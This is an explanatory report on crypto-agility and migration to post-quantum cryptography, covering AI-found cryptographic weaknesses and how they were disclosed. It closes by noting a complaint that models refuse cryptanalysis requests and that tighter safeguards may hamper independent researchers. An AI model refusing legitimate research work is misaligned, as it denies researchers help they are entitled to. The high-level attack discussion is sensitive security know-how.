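An organisation first needs an inventory of the algorithms and key lengths it uses, where it uses them and what data they protect. Without one, it will spend months searching for an algorithm after learning that it is broken. Barker and colleagues recommend adding automatic detection to the tools that companies already use to track their software and equipment, then ranking the findings by risk.

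The second is an interface between applications and cryptography. An email program that contains its own ECDSA code needs rewriting when ECDSA must be replaced. If the program instead calls a shared library to sign messages, an administrator can change the algorithm in the library's settings. The settings can also treat old and new data differently, for example by blocking new encryption with Triple DES but still allowing decryption so that people can read their old files.

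Devices in the field also need a way to receive new algorithms. This is often the hardest part, because nobody can rewrite a circuit in a finished chip. Many devices check a signature on their own software each time they start, using a public key and program fixed at manufacture. Barker and colleagues advise choosing a signature scheme that will stay secure for the device's whole lifetime. A hash-based scheme such as SLH-DSA is a natural choice, since its long signatures add little to a software update of several megabytes. If an old system cannot be modified safely, an organisation can put a separate device in front of it to handle the cryptography.

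### Changing one signature algorithm

Suppose a company that makes water pump controllers signs their software updates with ECDSA and has to move to ML-DSA. It can update the signature-checking code over a network in 30,000 of the 40,000 controllers in use, but the other 10,000 have that code in permanent memory. The figures are invented, but the obstacles are among those that Barker and colleagues describe.

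| Task | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Find every use of ECDSA | 3 months | Code from suppliers and old product lines |
| Get signing equipment that supports ML-DSA | 9 months | Waiting for the manufacturer |
| Test the new code on every model | 6 months | Limited memory, since an ML-DSA-44 signature has 2,420 bytes and an ECDSA one 64 |
| Update 30,000 controllers remotely | 3 months | Controllers that are switched off or out of contact |
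| Replace 10,000 controllers | 24 months | Ten crews replacing two each per working day |

The remote updates can go out while the crews are working, so the whole change takes 42 months. Writing the code that calls ML-DSA instead of ECDSA might take a few days. If every controller had been updatable, the company would have finished in 21 months. If its signing equipment had also supported ML-DSA already, it would have finished in 12 months.

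The order of the work matters too. The controllers will accept the new checking code only in an update signed with ECDSA, so the company must finish before attackers can forge ECDSA signatures and send updates of their own. The company also has to remove the old key from every controller, which it can't do until it no longer needs to send anything signed with ECDSA. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains the risk of keeping both keys in the case of website certificates, where a device that trusts both is still open to forgeries made with the old one.

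Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors to show them how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its software. If changing it means replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. He also notes that official deadlines can take a long time to work. The US government told its agencies to sign their internet address records by December 2009, and nearly 17 years later NIST's scans still find federal domains without signatures.

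### What agility costs

A system that supports several algorithms gives attackers more options. When two computers connect, they usually exchange lists of the algorithms they support and pick the best one they share. In a downgrade attack, someone between them deletes the strong algorithms from the lists, so the computers settle on a weak one. To prevent this, the protocol has to check that nobody has altered the lists, and that check must itself use a strong algorithm.

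More options also mean more code and more testing. A protocol with three ways to agree on a key, four signature schemes and three ciphers has 36 combinations, and hardly anyone will use most of them. Bugs in rarely used code can go unnoticed for years. Barker and colleagues therefore recommend removing old algorithms once nobody should be using them. Administrators often hesitate because removal might stop some customers from connecting. Web browsers kept supporting RC4, a flawed cipher, until the engineer Andrei Popov led a campaign against it.

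Hybrids, which combine an old algorithm with a post-quantum one, protect against a flaw in either algorithm as long as the other holds. But they have similar drawbacks. A hybrid signature needs two public keys, and the organisation may have to make a second change later, when it drops the old algorithm. Such drawbacks are a reason to support a few well-chosen algorithms and make them easy to replace, rather than support as many as possible.

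### Ciphers that few people have studied

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* argued that AI cryptanalysis most endangers algorithms that have had little public scrutiny, such as proprietary ciphers in industrial equipment and homemade protocols. Some have survived only because no expert thought them worth the time. That protection is disappearing now that a search costs $100,000 or less. Someone who breaks an obscure product may also have good reason to keep quiet, whereas researchers who break a well-known standard usually publish.

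Little of the published evidence directly concerns products whose designs no outsider has reviewed. The attack on 13 rounds of LEA suggests that attacks progress faster against less-studied ciphers than against AES, but LEA is a published standard. The flaw in SpoC is better evidence, because a very simple attack recovered the key of a complete scheme that had already been through part of a NIST competition. An unreviewed design could easily contain a flaw that is as simple to exploit.

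Keeping a cipher secret offers some protection, because an attacker first has to work out its design. But anyone who can buy the product can take it apart to learn the design, and the first person to review it seriously is then an attacker. An organisation should therefore identify its non-standard algorithms early in its inventory and replace them with standard ones where it can.

### Why waiting is the wrong response

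Post-quantum cryptography is still worth adopting after HAWK's failure. The July attacks did not affect any finished post-quantum standard, and the alternative is to stay with RSA and elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer would break. CIRG recommended continuing the move even after reviewing the quantum attack on structured lattices, because breaking today's systems would take far fewer quantum resources.

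ML-KEM or ML-DSA could fail, and an organisation that moves now might then have to move again. This is the better argument for delay. But most of the pump company's work would still be useful whatever the next algorithm was, because the company would already have its inventory and updatable controllers. Hybrids reduce the risk further.

Waiting also does harm that nobody can undo, because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Data that must stay secret for many years therefore already needs protection. Signatures are less urgent in this respect, because an attacker can't use a future computer to impersonate someone in the past. The exception is equipment that will still be checking the same signatures in 20 years.

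NIST did not slow its move to post-quantum cryptography after July. In October it published the final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the standards that have to go and what should replace them. In its December statement it said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to accelerate their plans. Soghoian, however, warned that a rushed migration would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. Hurst reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its existing timetable, under which organisations with critical systems should finish their most important changes by 1 January 2031.

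## AI cryptanalysis and disclosure from August to December 2026

### July's open question

Anthropic could publish its July attacks without endangering anyone, because nobody used HAWK and nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES. In the same announcement, Anthropic asked what researchers should do in the harder case where a model finds a weakness that attackers could exploit immediately. It offered no answer and wrote that academics, governments and industry would have to help find one. It also promised to hold an academic workshop within weeks on the role of language models in security and cryptography research.

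In a July passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Matthew Green argued that AI could not have become good at cryptanalysis at a better time, because the world was already replacing RSA and elliptic curves and was still examining new schemes. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine every hard problem that public-key cryptography could use. In September, Pimpale (2026) treated that possibility as a real danger in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, because he considered the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky.

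### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Anthropic's next widely noticed result did concern cryptography in everyday use, but it was reassuring. An elliptic-curve signature uses a curve whose equation contains a constant that everyone shares. For several curves in the US standards, anyone can compute the constant by hashing a random-looking number called a seed. Publishing the seed is meant to show that the designers didn't choose the constant directly. But someone who secretly knew how to break one curve in a million could have tried about a million seeds and published one that gave a breakable curve.

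The NSA supplied the seeds for the ECDSA curves in a standard adopted in 2000 and didn't explain where they came from, so some people suspected a backdoor. People looking for the source had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

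This makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, but it is not evidence about other kinds of weakness. Anthropic had no reason to withhold the finding because attackers could not use it.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the post-quantum standards that organisations are now adopting. Unreleased Claude models helped produce it. The attack requires a quantum computer and is too slow to work at the sizes used in the standards, even on a very large one.

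Both standards rely on a problem called module learning with errors (module-LWE). Equations such as 2x + y = 8 and x + 3y = 9 are easy to solve, giving x = 3 and y = 2. If someone adds a small random error to each right-hand side and reveals only the remainders after division by a fixed number, the usual method fails because each step makes the errors larger. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to find the answer. Module-LWE has the same form but uses polynomials like HAWK's instead of ordinary numbers, which makes the keys much smaller.

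Anthropic's algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For a fixed rank, the number of steps is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. As an illustration, n^(log₂ n) is 2^64 for n = 256, 2^81 for n = 512 and 2^100 for n = 1,024. An exponential attack that took 2^(n/4) steps would need 2^64, 2^128 and 2^256 steps for the same values of n. Longer polynomials therefore protect against quantum attackers much less than cryptographers had believed.

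The illustration leaves out the constants and the effect of the rank, which make the real attack impractical. According to CIRG, the group of cryptographers that reviewed the work, the exponent also grows with a power of the rank. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank, so the improvement does not apply to how these standards scale. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. CIRG used AI models to improve the attack and to estimate how many operations it needs, but the margin is so wide that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

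CIRG expected the attack to improve soon but did not know whether the improvements would make real systems easier to break. It advised new users of the standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support. It also distinguished the result from recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. Those attacks depend on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is.

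*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) recommended that people who already use the standards do nothing yet. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all support ML-KEM. Ryan thought a hurried change of keys or algorithms was more likely to expose data than the new attack was. He added FN-DSA, the standard based on Falcon, to the list of schemes whose strength cryptographers should reassess, and expected the reassessment to take weeks or months.

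The strongest early reaction was in *Now It Can Be Told*, where Aaronson (2026), who had seen only the paper's title, wrote that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He recalled asking in 2022 why designers would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting the larger keys of unstructured lattices. After Anthropic released the paper, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources needed for a higher rank, a qualification that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

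*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic had lost some long-term confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA but still called them two of "the strongest public key algorithms available". Both positions are reasonable. The result threatens no current key, but cryptographers had counted on structured lattices being about as hard to attack as unstructured ones, and that now looks wrong for quantum computers and very long polynomials. Like the July attack on HAWK, this attack exploits the ring's extra structure.

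### Two weeks of rumours

Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Word leaked, and *Nature* published a story on 26 November about a possible cryptographic breakthrough. Two days later, *The Guardian* reported that AI companies were holding back findings that could undermine internet security. There were also rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

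Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Anyone can test a guessed title by hashing it and comparing the result with the posted hash. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched.

CIRG's launch added to the speculation. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes the group's purpose as advising researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects. On the morning of 30 November, the group's website listed 21 members and linked to a first statement that it had not yet published. Knodel (2026) observed in *How to Respond Not if but When* that people took the existence of a group for calm communication as a sign of catastrophe.

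Knodel thought journalists and commentators should have waited for the disclosure. Aaronson thought Anthropic should have released the paper once the rumours started, since it posed no immediate danger. Aaronson has the better argument, because by the last few days the secrecy protected nobody and the public could not tell an impractical quantum attack from a break of the encryption it was using. The delay did give reviewers time to prepare an assessment, which appeared on the same day as the papers and prevented much confusion.

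### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

The next warning came on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited other discoveries, privately disclosed by AI companies, that affected the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agency told operators to list their public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue and manage keys, and decide what to do about equipment that can't be patched. New purchases for those networks already had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the general federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

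The NSA's notice described "a significant threat", but a joint statement on the same day by the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The statements conflict less than they appear to, because a threat can be serious without being immediate. In the notice's full text, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the significant threat is the new discoveries together with the existing danger from quantum computers. The NSA also stressed that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

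Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the US had briefed, told The Record that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The NCSC also saw no immediate threat. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

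On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that the US warning referred to their work. Researchers at both companies had been testing unreleased models in recent months, and each group separately came across mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography that the internet relies on. These weaknesses have always existed. The companies wrote that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They decided to switch their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and to finish critical systems sooner.

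They also wrote that the weaknesses had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers. This corrected a misunderstanding from Otto's report of 2 December, which had presented the NSA's advice as a response to those papers. The lattice attack could hardly have been the reason for the advice, because it concerns the standards the NSA was telling people to adopt.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break an algorithm completely. The statement also does not make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. Commentators soon published guesses, but neither the companies nor governments have confirmed any of them. The Financial Times reported that the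 findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

Investors reacted without these facts. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week and cybersecurity shares rose, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The title comes from a US official, who also assured the public that nobody was draining bank accounts and that there was no need to hoard food. The joint statement lifted Bitcoin from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but the gain was gone by mid-afternoon.

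### The reported request for a pause

The companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer, much longer than the public knew, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. He writes that they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei names no sources for this account, which is more alarming than the joint statement but compatible with it, because a weakness that nobody has yet turned into an attack is not an immediate threat.

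The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency made the request weeks earlier, before the November rumours, and wanted a small team working closely with it to do any further research. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed such accounts. The companies' statement did not announce a pause or deny that one had been requested.

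### How the disclosures compare

| | July | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A candidate scheme and a shortened cipher | Problems behind two post-quantum standards | Some cryptography in use |
| First outsiders told | HAWK's designers, US government and industry partners | Independent cryptographers and the US government | US government |
| Published | Papers and code | Papers | The fact that weaknesses exist |
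| Withheld | Details of attacks on LEA, Serpent and other algorithms | No known part of the attack | Algorithms, methods and exact discovery dates |
| Outside confirmation | HAWK's designers | CIRG's review | The NCSC |

In July, Anthropic withheld some details because it was still studying the attacks. In December, it did so because publishing them would have been dangerous. HAWK's designers could remove the risk by withdrawing their scheme, but many defenders would need years to replace an algorithm already used in millions of devices, while an attacker who learned of a weakness could start working on an attack at once.

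Because of the secrecy, however, an organisation that uses several older algorithms can't tell which to replace first and has to take the urgency on trust. Outside cryptographers can't check whether the weaknesses are as limited as the companies believe or as serious as the NSA's advice implies. The NCSC's confirmation helps, but the NCSC is a government agency that can't show its reasoning either.

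### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued on 4 December that governments should not slow cryptanalysis (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people trust cryptography because it has survived decades of open attack, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She does support giving defenders time before researchers reveal a dangerous weakness. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography.

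Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement. They have an even more direct interest in being allowed to continue, but the events of 2026 support her on the likelihood of rediscovery. In July, other researchers published similar attacks on both HAWK and AES within days of Anthropic's, and two companies working separately found the December weaknesses. If such overlap is common, a pause at two American companies would probably not keep a discovery from everyone else for long.

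The case for restriction is that it might delay others long enough to matter. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to get closer to breaking encryption. A pause would not erase what the companies already know, but it might stop them from turning a weakness into a finished attack that a spy could copy. Limiting the work to a small team would also mean fewer people could leak it, which is an advantage given what happened in November.

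The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems, and US agencies have until 2030. A pause of a few months would cover only a small part of that period and would also stop the companies from learning how serious the weaknesses are. It therefore seems better to continue the research and restrict access to dangerous findings than to pause all of it, provided the companies can keep the findings secure.

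That condition is hard for outsiders to judge, because the companies largely police their own security. The NSA has conflicting interests as a supervisor. It protects US government systems but also breaks other countries' codes, so it may benefit when few people know about a weakness. Its unexplained choices can arouse suspicion for years even when the explanation is harmless, as happened with the elliptic-curve seeds. VandeHei compares its unpublicised reviews of unreleased AI models to a secret regulatory regime, although he considers its handling of the encryption findings sensible.

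The commentator Lovelace objects that the companies never asked whether they should do this work, and that everyone else now has to deal with the consequences. He is right that others are affected, since organisations must replace their systems sooner than they had planned. But the companies did not create the weaknesses, and someone less willing to report them might have found them first.

The companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Saarinen had already complained in August about models refusing such requests. Stricter safeguards will probably make it harder for independent cryptographers to look for the same weaknesses or check what the companies report.
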